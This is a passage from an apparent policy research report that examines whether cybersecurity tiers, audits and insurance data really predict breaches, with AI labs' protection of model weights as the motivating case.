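Some organisations are also more attractive targets. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best-supported security measures, because more attackers go after them. The same will probably be true of the lab with the most capable model. If that lab stops 95 per cent of serious operations but faces ten a year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A lesser rival that stops only 80 per cent but faces one a year has a 20 per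 cent chance. The first lab is twice as likely to lose its weights despite having much better security. The 95 per cent figure describes the lab's defences, but a government worried about theft needs to know the 40 per cent figure.

Reverse causation is a further problem, because some firms upgrade their security after a breach. In the Israeli data, each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance that the firm had handled an attack. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to firms that bought security after an incident or because they knew they were targets. They cite the same pattern in US hospitals, where one study found that security investment was associated with more breaches. Another study looked separately at investment made before any breach and found that it was associated with fewer later breaches.

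To deal with timing, Gandal and colleagues used guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. Firms that had fully implemented it had probably improved their security before the period in which the survey counted attacks, which began in 2019 at the earliest. The analysis also controlled for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. When it used only the differences in security associated with following the guidance, the estimated effect changed from positive to negative, with each extra measure reducing the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points.

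That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from a cut of about 10 points to an increase of about one. The method also assumes that vigilant firms differ from others only in how many measures they have. They might also configure the same measures better, in which case the estimate overstates the measures' effect. Still, the reversal is a good reason to distrust any raw comparison between tiers, whichever tier it favours.

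Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, put these problems into a general causal model. Researchers can't measure threat, exposure or security directly, so they have to infer each from several indicators. Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics, which don't account for threat and exposure, can produce a spurious link between more compromises and higher security spending or installing updates. Once a study accounts for both factors, indicators of security explain an important part of the differences in compromise rates, especially if the study uses many indicators. This gives some support to tiers, which combine many measures. It also suggests that a study should record the details behind each tier, since the tier number is only one indicator.

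### How many lab-years it would take

Suppose someone solved all of these problems. They would still need enough organisations. Take a lower tier with a 10 per cent yearly intrusion rate and a higher tier with a 5 per cent rate, both illustrative. The usual approximation for the number of organisation-years needed in each tier is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, which limits how often a study finds a difference that isn't there. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the answer is about 430 organisation-years per tier, which would take five labs at each tier about 86 years to accumulate.

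Poor detection increases the number of organisation-years needed. If both tiers detect only 30 per cent of intrusions, the study has to distinguish detected rates of 3 per cent and 1.5 per cent, which takes about 1,530 organisation-years per tier. The formula also treats every year as independent, but ten years at one lab with the same weakness provide less information than one year at each of ten labs.

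A clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. If thefts happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in N lab-years is e^(−rN). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

r = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Five labs with no thefts over four years make 20 lab-years, so the limit is 0.15 thefts per lab per year. At that rate, a lab would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one theft in the next four years.

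If the labs detect only a share d of thefts, the limit becomes 3 / (N × d). With d at 30 per cent, it rises to 0.5 thefts per lab per year. At that rate, the five labs would on average suffer ten thefts in four years and detect three, but they would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting none. These inputs are also invented, and the actual number of thefts from leading labs is unknown.

Bayesian methods can do more with small samples, because they begin with an estimate from elsewhere and adjust it as data arrives. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) takes this approach to a firm's incident rate, moving industry-wide figures towards the firm's own record over time. But with so few lab-years, the result depends heavily on the starting estimate and how much weight it gets. Suppose two analysts both begin at 0.10 thefts a year. The first gives this guess the weight of 10 lab-years of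 data, and the second gives it 100. After 20 lab-years without a theft, the first analyst's estimate is 0.033 and the second's is 0.083, 2.5 times as high.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* also covers only attacks that exploit software flaws. It lists phishing, stolen credentials, misconfiguration and supply chains as matters for a larger model. For model weights, an analyst would also have to add bribery and insiders.

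### What each kind of evidence can show

Since labs can't supply enough data, most of the evidence has to come from other organisations or from tests. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly in order of usefulness for the ranking test.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance claims | Whether firms with better security have fewer costly incidents, including some that never become public | Mostly crime with a measurable loss; insurers publish few details of their methods |
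| Surveys | How internal measures relate to incidents across many industries | Firms report both their own security and their own incidents |
| Disclosed breaches | Whether an organisation with a given rating later announced a breach | Misses whatever organisations fail to notice or choose not to disclose |
| Outside scans | How well a firm maintains the systems that attackers can see from the internet | Shows security and not outcomes; can't see insiders or internal controls |
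| Red-team results | How many of a known number of attacks succeed, and how many the defenders notice | Few tests; testers may be weaker than the real attackers |
| Case studies | How a particular attacker got in and which measures failed | No count of similar organisations that escaped |

Insurance claims come first mainly because a large insurer could plausibly collect enough records. At-Bay, an insurer whose data appears in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, had a claims frequency of 0.12 per cent. By the formula above, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 39,000 records per tier, which is more than the AI industry could collect. A claim also involves a real loss, whereas many academic studies count infected devices that may never have cost the firm anything. However, claims data would miss any theft that nobody notices.

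Outside scans give good data about a small part of a network, while questionnaires give poorer data about the whole network. Scans are much more useful when linked to insurance claims or breaches. Many breaches are disclosed because notification laws require it, but those laws mostly concern personal data, so the theft of a model might not have to be disclosed.

Red-team results are the best of these for calibration, because the testers know how many attacks they launched. Red-team results and case studies are also the most useful for transfer, since claims and surveys contain few known state operations. A case study can't provide a rate, but it can be evidence against a prediction. One theft by an ordinary employee at a lab rated SL3 would be some evidence that the rating overstated the lab's protection, although "likely" allows for some failures. Several such thefts would be strong evidence.

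Woods and Böhme asked which security measures effectively reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". They relied on academic studies, which mostly use publicly reported incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* later added reports from insurers and security firms, for a total of 18 studies, and looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top. It found enough agreement to rank some measures, but few of the studies could show that a measure caused the better results.

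### Justifying a tier by engineering

Other fields estimate risk without outcome statistics. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting pump and valve failures, which are common enough to measure, and working out which combinations of failures would damage the core. A lab could try to justify its security level in the same way, and will largely have to, because thefts of weights are so rare.

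*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes how such an argument might work. The analyst divides possible attacks into scenarios that don't overlap. For each scenario, the analyst multiplies the chance that it occurs, the size of the loss, and the chance that harm still results with the controls in place. The expected loss is the sum of these products, plus any losses that the controls themselves cause. The analyst can set the remaining chance of harm in a scenario to zero if a completed argument shows that a control always works there, but not on the basis of a planned control or a half-installed patch.

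Prediction is hard here because attackers respond to defences. Suppose a lab faces ten theft attempts a year, five by phishing and five by bribery, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. The lab can expect 0.2 thefts a year. It then blocks phishing completely, which removes half the estimated risk. The expected number falls to 0.1 if the phishers give up, but stays at 0.2 if they all switch to bribery. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the general point that removing a share of the estimated risk need not reduce the rate of incidents by the same share, and it calls for randomised or otherwise well-justified causal evaluation to find out what a policy achieves.

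An analysis of Cyber Essentials shows how a calculation on paper can differ from practice. Researchers invented four companies and drew 200 real software vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected at least one of the companies. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5 per cent of the 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install patches promptly, and many don't. Real attackers also choose which vulnerabilities to exploit, so they can look for the remaining 1.5 per cent, which is about two vulnerabilities.

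Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites an argument by the computer scientists Herley and Van Oorschot that a security proof about a model of a system applies to the real system only if the link between model and system is as rigorous as the proof.

An engineering case for a security level needs a nearly complete list of routes to the weights, measured failure rates for the defences on each route, and a realistic account of what attackers will do when one route closes. It also has to identify which defences could fail together, and someone has to check that the lab built what the case describes.

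Some controls can meet these conditions much better than others. For example, the hardware limit on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard slows a theft over that connection however skilled the attacker is. An assessor can test whether the hardware enforces the limit, look for other ways to get the weights out of the building, and ask whether a thief could compress them. Engineering reasoning could be convincing here without theft statistics. An insider-threat programme has no comparable physical limit. Its success depends on how many employees would take a bribe and how many colleagues would notice, so the insider part of an SL3 claim needs evidence from real cases or realistic tests.

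## Checking whether the assessment measured real security

Inaccurate ratings alone can stop a tier from predicting intrusions. Suppose, with invented rates, that firms meeting a standard have a 5 per cent chance of an intrusion each year and all other firms have a 15 per cent chance. If only a quarter of the firms that claim to meet the standard actually meet it, the claimants' overall rate is 12.5 per cent (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 15). By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study would need about 140 organisation-years per group to detect the difference between firms that meet the standard and firms that don't, but about 3,000 to detect the difference between claimants and other firms. Researchers running a smaller study would probably conclude that the standard does nothing, because the false claims shrink the difference they measure.

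When government assessors checked US defence contractors, about a quarter met all their requirements, so a quarter is not an extreme assumption.

### Four ways to rate a company

The cheapest method is self-attestation, in which the company fills in a questionnaire or signs a statement. The person answering may misread a requirement or not know what happens on every system. The company also has a reason to rate itself generously, because a good answer can win a contract.

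In a document audit, an outside assessor reads the company's policies, network diagrams and records. This catches a company that has no security plan. But a good policy can describe a control that nobody switched on, and an assessor who only reads documents may never find out.

In a sampled technical check, the assessor looks at real machines and asks staff to demonstrate controls. The main risk is missing a rare fault. Suppose ten of a company's 500 servers lack multi-factor login and the assessor examines 20 of the 500 at random. The assessor has about a two in three chance of missing all ten, and would need to examine about 130 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An attacker may need only one unprotected server, so a sample that estimates the average level of protection well can still be a poor test of security.

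Continuous measurement uses software to collect scan results and settings all year, so it can catch a control that lapses the week after an audit. It covers only the machines connected to it and the faults the software can recognise. It mostly misses bribery and careless sharing of access.

The U.S. Defense Department uses the first three methods to check contractors against NIST SP 800-171, the 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Its rule in the Federal Register (2020) assigns a confidence level to each depth of assessment. Contractors carry out the Basic assessment themselves, and government staff carry out the Medium and High assessments. DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre for contractors, describes Medium as a document review and High as a document review plus direct checks of the controls.

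### What happened when assessors checked contractors

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A score of 105 can therefore mean one serious gap or five minor ones, which probably carry very different risks.

For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable for the audit, for example because they did not keep the protected information on their own systems. The auditors found deficiencies at the remaining nine, including problems with multi-factor login, weak passwords and unfixed vulnerabilities.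 Nine firms from a non-random sample are not enough to estimate an industry-wide rate. The audit provides firmer evidence about the department itself, whose contracting offices had no process for verifying security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved protected information.

In a later, larger check, DIBCAC assessed about 300 companies and found that only 25 per cent met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. If the 300 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 20 and 30 per cent, but the centre may not have chosen them at random. About 20,000 companies had filed scores by then, and John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs DIBCAC, said many of those scores were "very, very, very high". He worried that they gave the companies and the government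 a false sense of security.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how large the error can be. It scored itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its score was actually −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. The Record reports that the company was failing 78 per cent of the requirements. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, it paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

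Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this as the ninth settlement under a Justice Department cyber fraud initiative that began in 2021. Centene and its subsidiary Health Net also paid about $11.25 million to settle allegations, which they denied, involving a different NIST standard, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Nine settlements in about four years is very few compared with 20,000 filed scores. The law also applies only to firms that knew, or should have known, that their claims were false, and proving this often depends on someone inside the company. A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case and received $851,000. Honest mistakes, which may be more common, mostly go uncorrected.

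Contractors now seem less sure of their scores. In a 2026 Merrill Research survey, the average self-reported score rose to 51 from 33 the year before, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). But only 65 per cent of contractors were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 per cent in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey, and MeriTalk notes that only 67 per cent of respondents had submitted a score. Still, the drop in confidence is large. One possible reason is that firms checked their own answers more carefully because outside assessments were approaching.

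### CMMC and its suspension

The department created CMMC in 2020 to solve this problem. Level 2 keeps the same 110 requirements. It mainly adds checks by outside firms on contractors that handle defence-related information, and these contractors must also affirm each year that they still comply. Government assessors would check companies at Level 3.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the department's plan to phase this in over three years from November 2025. The outside firms must first pass a government assessment themselves. This is a sensible safeguard, but it slows recruitment. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors. If 20,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 a year. GAO warned that the department had not worked out how to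 handle a shortage of assessors. The department could waive the requirement, but doing so often would defeat its purpose.

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the outside certification phase, four months before it was due to begin, but kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). It cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). GAO quotes the department's 2021 cost estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, whereas the Small Business Administration puts the cost of certification at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure may include more than the assessor's fee.

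SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses during its review and that over half supported the pause. Many came from the firms that would have to pay, so this support is weak evidence about whether certification works. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said CMMC should rely less on point-in-time assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

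The 110 requirements still apply during the suspension. The department enforces them through self-assessments and some government-led checks, so most ratings again come from self-assessment, the method that produced MORSECORP's score of 104. The review also affects AI labs because it leaves unclear what CMMC Level 3, part of RAND's SL3 benchmark, will involve.

### Similar gaps in Australia and in payment cards

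Australian government bodies have had the same trouble with self-assessment. In *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* (2021), the Audit Office of New South Wales examined nine state agencies against a policy that includes the Essential Eight. None of the nine could support all of its self-assessed ratings with evidence, and the auditors concluded that agencies tended to rate themselves too highly. The sample is small, but none of these agencies needed a good rating to win a contract, so optimism and poor records may be enough to inflate scores.

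Ratings can also change when security does not. The share of Australian federal bodies reaching Maturity Level Two across the Essential Eight fell from 25 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2024, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's report on 2024. The agency had made the requirements stricter between those two years. Anyone comparing levels over time therefore needs to know which version of the standard each rating used.

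Payment card security assessments provide evidence about how long compliance lasts. Companies that handle card data must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, also checks companies partway between their yearly validations. Its *2020 Payment Security Report* found that the share still fully compliant at these interim checks fell from a high of 55.4 per cent in 2016 to 27.9 per cent in 2019. Many of the others may have fallen only slightly short, since one lapse is enough to lose full compliance.

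Verizon also reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This could mean that compliance protects companies, but an investigator who knows a breach happened will also look harder for a failed requirement than an assessor on a routine visit. The right comparison is with companies that were investigated just as thoroughly but had no breach.

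The tools that check compliance can fail too. Rahaman, Wang and Yao, in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), built an online shop in which they could switch 35 known vulnerabilities on and off, and used it to test six approved scanning services. None of the six fully followed the official scanning guidelines, and they issued certificates to shops that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The test shop is a good model for checking other schemes, because the researchers planted the faults and so knew what each scanner should have found.

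### Hospitals that adopt security on paper

An accurate inventory of controls can still mislead if staff barely use the controls. Angst, Block and colleagues studied this problem in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), using panel data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished symbolic adoption, where a hospital buys security technology mainly to look respectable to outsiders, from substantive adoption, where the technology becomes part of daily work.

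The researchers could not watch staff at 5,000 hospitals, so they used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that groups organisations by how their breach risk changes over time and estimates which traits go with each group. Hospitals in the group they labelled symbolic tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, to belong to smaller health systems, and to be less adventurous with technology.

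The study found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Symbolic adoption made security investment less effective and breaches more likely, while hospitals that integrated security more deeply had fewer breaches, though the benefit took time to appear. However, the study inferred which hospitals had adopted security symbolically from their traits and breach records, without inspecting how they used their tools. A small, old hospital might have more breaches because it has fewer skilled staff, even if it takes security seriously. The study therefore supports the claim that counting purchases is a poor measure of security more strongly than the claim that symbolic motives cause breaches.

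An AI lab could have the same problem. Suppose it requires two people to approve every export of model weights, but the second person approves each request within seconds because refusing would delay a colleague's experiment. A document audit and a technical check would both find the control in place. To discover the problem, an assessor would have to look at the approval records or submit a request that the second person ought to refuse.

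### What makes verification strong or weak

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a separate RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) used case studies and 17 interviews to compare how well such checks work in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They concluded that without independent verification, even well-meaning organisations may fail to meet their obligations.

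Their health care case resembles the defence one. Under HIPAA, the US law on protecting patient information, regulators at first relied mainly on self-assessment. When they began auditing a sample of organisations without waiting for a complaint, they found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

Independent audits can also be inadequate. The HIPAA regulator oversees more than a million organisations, yet its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60. In 2024 an inspector general found that the regulator's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. Long delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use unapproved cloud services. The chemical industry's regulator went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, so a facility could pass an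 honestly conducted audit against outdated requirements.

Nuclear regulators seem to use their inspectors better. Plants must report performance indicators and security events, and regulators direct inspections towards plants with repeated or serious problems. This works if plants report honestly, which is easier to ensure when the regulator can visit them and take away their licences. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, so a regulator could probably inspect all of them closely. It would more likely be short of inspectors who understand both AI systems and state-level attacks.

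Mitch and colleagues also found that auditors often act as advisers, explaining requirements and helping organisations close gaps. That probably improves security, but it makes the auditor a less neutral judge of the result. The study's biggest limitation is that little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations were. The researchers could not tell which approaches produce the best security, so they drew lessons about compliance and used them to sketch four ways of governing AI security.

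### What happens once a score matters

A score becomes less informative when contracts depend on it, because companies change whatever raises the score most cheaply. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid standards may treat compliance as box-ticking and assume that completing the checklist makes them secure. Suppose an AI lab can afford either to close its last gaps against NIST SP 800-171, a recognised standard, or to install a hardware limit on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. The hardware limit might do more to prevent theft but would earn few or no points, so a lab preparing for an assessment will be tempted to close the gaps instead.

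Companies can also shrink the part of the organisation that the assessor examines. This sometimes improves security, because a lab that moves every copy of its weights into one closed network has fewer places to defend. But a lab could instead draw the boundary around its main training cluster and leave out an evaluation server that also holds a copy. The assessor would see a small system in both cases, but only the first lab would be safer. The assessor therefore needs to search for copies outside the boundary rather than rely only on the company's own map. Even the customer may not know what belongs inside the boundary, as the Defense Department's failure to track which contractors held protected information shows.

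The assessed company also usually chooses and pays its assessor, so a strict assessor risks losing the next contract to a lenient one. Direct evidence from cybersecurity is scarce, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a field experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher.

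For a random half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. Security is also harder to re-measure than chimney emissions. Still, the result is a strong reason to worry about any security certificate whose buyer chooses the examiner.

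MORSECORP's consultant is an exception, because The Record reported that the company hired the consultant who gave it a score of −142. The consultant was giving private advice, and the company did not have to publish the result. Payment may distort an assessment mainly when the company needs to show the result to a customer.

### Whether a required baseline still raises the floor

Even an imperfect requirement might help if it pushes the weakest firms to act. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, former Defense Department official Arrington (2026) argued against loosening the standard during the suspension. Ellis gave some evidence for this view, describing one contractor whose score rose from around −200 to a positive two-digit number within a few years of its first government review. A firm that scores −200 lacks almost all the required protections, so the change probably made this one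 much harder to attack.

The rise in average self-reported scores is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Firms may have improved their security, or they may have learned to give better answers. The average would also rise if the weakest firms left the defence market, which the department says the cost of CMMC was causing. Some basic gaps have also persisted. Multi-factor login was among the failures the inspector general found in 2019, and in 2026 a DIBCAC official still named it as one of the two requirements contractors struggle with most, according to Federal News Network (2026).

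Hospital studies provide better evidence because they look at breaches. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) analysed 243 hospitals with a statistical model that allows compliance and breaches to affect each other. Greater compliance went with significantly better actual security among hospitals with immature security operations, but made no difference among mature ones. The hospitals rated their own compliance, which is a weakness because self-ratings are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, since a checklist is most useful to an organisation that would otherwise have missed the items on it.

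Their later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), examined a US programme that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and had them attest that they met certain standards, including a review of security risks. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

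This is fairly good evidence that a required baseline can reduce ordinary intrusions, even when organisations attest to their own compliance. It is weaker evidence that high tiers protect AI labs. A leading lab probably resembles the mature hospitals more than the immature ones, so completing another general checklist may add little. SL3 is also supposed to stop malicious insiders, the only group for which Kwon and Johnson found no effect.

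## Weighing the evidence from breaches and insurance claims

Researchers and insurers have often studied whether security measures are associated with fewer later incidents. Some tested a single control, such as fast patching, others an overall score that combines many signs of good security, and others a named tier, such as a certificate or a maturity level. Evidence about single controls is easily mistaken for evidence about tiers.

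The evidence is strongest for single controls and fairly good for overall scores. For named tiers, firms with a basic certificate appear to have fewer ordinary incidents than firms without one, but there is almost no evidence on whether a high tier protects better than a middle one.

### Single controls

Much of the best evidence comes from insurers and brokers, who know which clients filed claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each control, it divided the incident rate among firms without the control by the rate among firms with it, so a ratio of 2 means firms without it had incidents twice as often.

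| Practice | Firms that had it | Incident rate without it ÷ rate with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that keep enforcing secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on individual computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| A monitoring team with alerts for unauthorised access | 88% | 2.19 |
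| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests of staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| A target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but only 4 per cent of firms lacked it. If the sample had 1,000 firms and 20 incidents, for example, a ratio near 5.58 would mean about four incidents among the 40 firms without hardening and 16 among the other 960. Those counts give a ratio of 6, and one fewer incident among the 40 would cut it to 4.5.

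The ratio also overstates how much the average firm could gain. If hardening caused the whole difference, getting the last 4 per cent of firms to adopt it would reduce total incidents by about 15 per cent. Patching high-severity flaws within a week has a much lower ratio, but three-quarters of firms did not aim to do it. On the same assumption, getting all of them to do it would cut total incidents by nearly half.

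That assumption is probably wrong, as the two patching rows suggest. The target for critical flaws has a lower ratio than the target for high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A likely explanation is that firms that quickly fix even high-severity flaws are unusually well run. Answers to the question would then reflect the quality of a firm's security team as well as the effect of patching.

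Multi-factor login had surprisingly weak results. Firms that required it for administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than firms that did not, with a ratio of 0.85, which Marsh McLennan treated as no discernible effect. Firms that also required it for remote access and for their most sensitive systems did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44. But *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a Microsoft study which found that multi-factor login reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99 per cent. Protecting individual accounts does not necessarily protect the company, because an attacker who can't get into a protected account may still find an unprotected one or a flaw that needs no password.

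The ratios do not show how well a set of controls works together. Multiplying the five highest would suggest that a firm with all five controls is about 170 times safer than a firm with none. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying them because firms that have one control tend to have the others, so each ratio includes some of the benefit of the rest. Tiers are sets of controls, so even good evidence for every control in a tier does not show how much the whole tier helps.

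Other insurers' data support a similar conclusion. Among the 128 measured effects in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reducing the number of exposed or badly configured systems ranked first and patching speed second. At the insurer Coalition, policyholders running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and those with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely. Both of the review's authors list Coalition as an affiliation, but bias is less of a worry because the controls they rank highest are mostly routine work that no one can sell as a product.

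Some of the differences come from firms' choice of products, which a general maturity rating might not cover. At-Bay found a claims frequency of 0.19 per cent among firms running their own Microsoft email servers, 0.14 per cent among those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent among those using Google's. Coalition's clients with exposed Fortinet devices, which provide remote access to company networks, were three times as likely to file a claim. Two firms with the same written policies and tier could face quite different risks because they bought different products.

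These studies mostly compare firms at one time, so they can't separate a control's effect from the effect of good management. The Israeli survey that Gandal and colleagues analysed does more to address this, since they used a government directive to isolate some of the differences in security. Their model suggests that six easy measures together reduce the share of firms handling an attack from 80 to 42 per cent, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. The six are:

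- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor login
- software that detects attacks on individual computers
- no unsupported software
- encryption of data, files and email

A fall of 38 points is large, but the survey counted failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the underlying estimate had a wide margin of error. In *A New Approach to Quantifying*, Gandal, Riordan and Bublil studied a separate data set of just under 1,000 small and medium British firms and found meaningful correlations between incidents and other factors, including precautions and vulnerabilities. Those data come from a single point in time, so reverse causation is again a problem.

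### Having a control and using it fully

Having the controls that insurers ask about no longer distinguishes safer firms from riskier ones, because nearly all firms now have them. The share with detection software on their computers rose from 82 to 91 per cent between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 reports, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent, and multi-factor login became nearly universal.

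Firms that use a security control more thoroughly still tend to have fewer breaches. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25-point increase in the percentage of a firm's computers running detection software was associated with a further 10 per cent fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm that covers all its computers is about 27 per cent less likely to have a breach than one that covers a quarter of them. Firms whose multi-factor login resists phishing were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions.

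These effects are much smaller than the ratios in the 2023 report. A 9 per cent reduction corresponds to a ratio of only 1.10. The newer figures make a different comparison, between firms that use a control fully and firms that use it partly or less well, so they probably give a better idea of what an already competent company can expect from improving one control.

Marsh also found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals do not block an intruder, so this result may reflect good management more than the exercises. According to Risk & Insurance, Marsh attributes the result to teams finding gaps during exercises and fixing them before an attack. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't show how much each contributes.

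The results are a problem for tiers that depend on yes-or-no answers. An AI lab that runs detection software on 60 per cent of its computers could get the same credit as one that runs it on all of them. An assessor who wants a rating to predict incidents should record the percentage and ask which computers are missing, because a gap of 5 per cent matters far more if it includes the servers that hold the weights.

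### Overall scores

Several companies sell security ratings that work somewhat like credit scores. They scan a firm's systems from the internet for problems such as unpatched software and bad configuration, then combine the findings into one score. Insurers and large customers can use the scores to compare firms without visiting them.

The scores do correlate with incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the rating company Bitsight and Marsh compared Bitsight's scan data with claims from November 2018 to June 2021. Bitsight's overall score was the strongest predictor, ahead of patching speed, one of its components. The overall score was also the best predictor in a later Bitsight study of ransomware. SecurityScorecard, a competitor, also worked with Marsh, but its best predictor was a narrower measure of the security of software and individual computers.

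Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) also describes a strong relationship between the quality of a firm's security practices and the probability of a reported incident. A rating company has an interest in that result and might not publish a study in which its score failed to predict incidents. Marsh's involvement helps because the claims data came from outside the rating company, but these studies are still not independent tests.

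Academic studies provide some outside support for the basic idea. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017) followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the number of open ports, points where a network accepts outside connections, predicted several signs of compromise. However, a company can show such signs without losing anything.

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast publicly reported incidents. They gave a machine-learning program 258 measurements of each organisation's network, including configuration errors and malicious traffic such as spam, and tested it against more than 1,000 incident reports. The program flagged about 90 per cent of the organisations that had incidents and about 10 per cent of those that did not.

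That is impressive for a method that uses only outside data, but its usefulness depends on how common incidents are. Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 organisations will report an incident next year. The program would flag 180 of the 200 that do and 980 of the 9,800 that don't. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged organisations would have an incident, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. The program would rank organisations by risk very well, even though most of its warnings would be false alarms. It was also trained only on incidents that became public.

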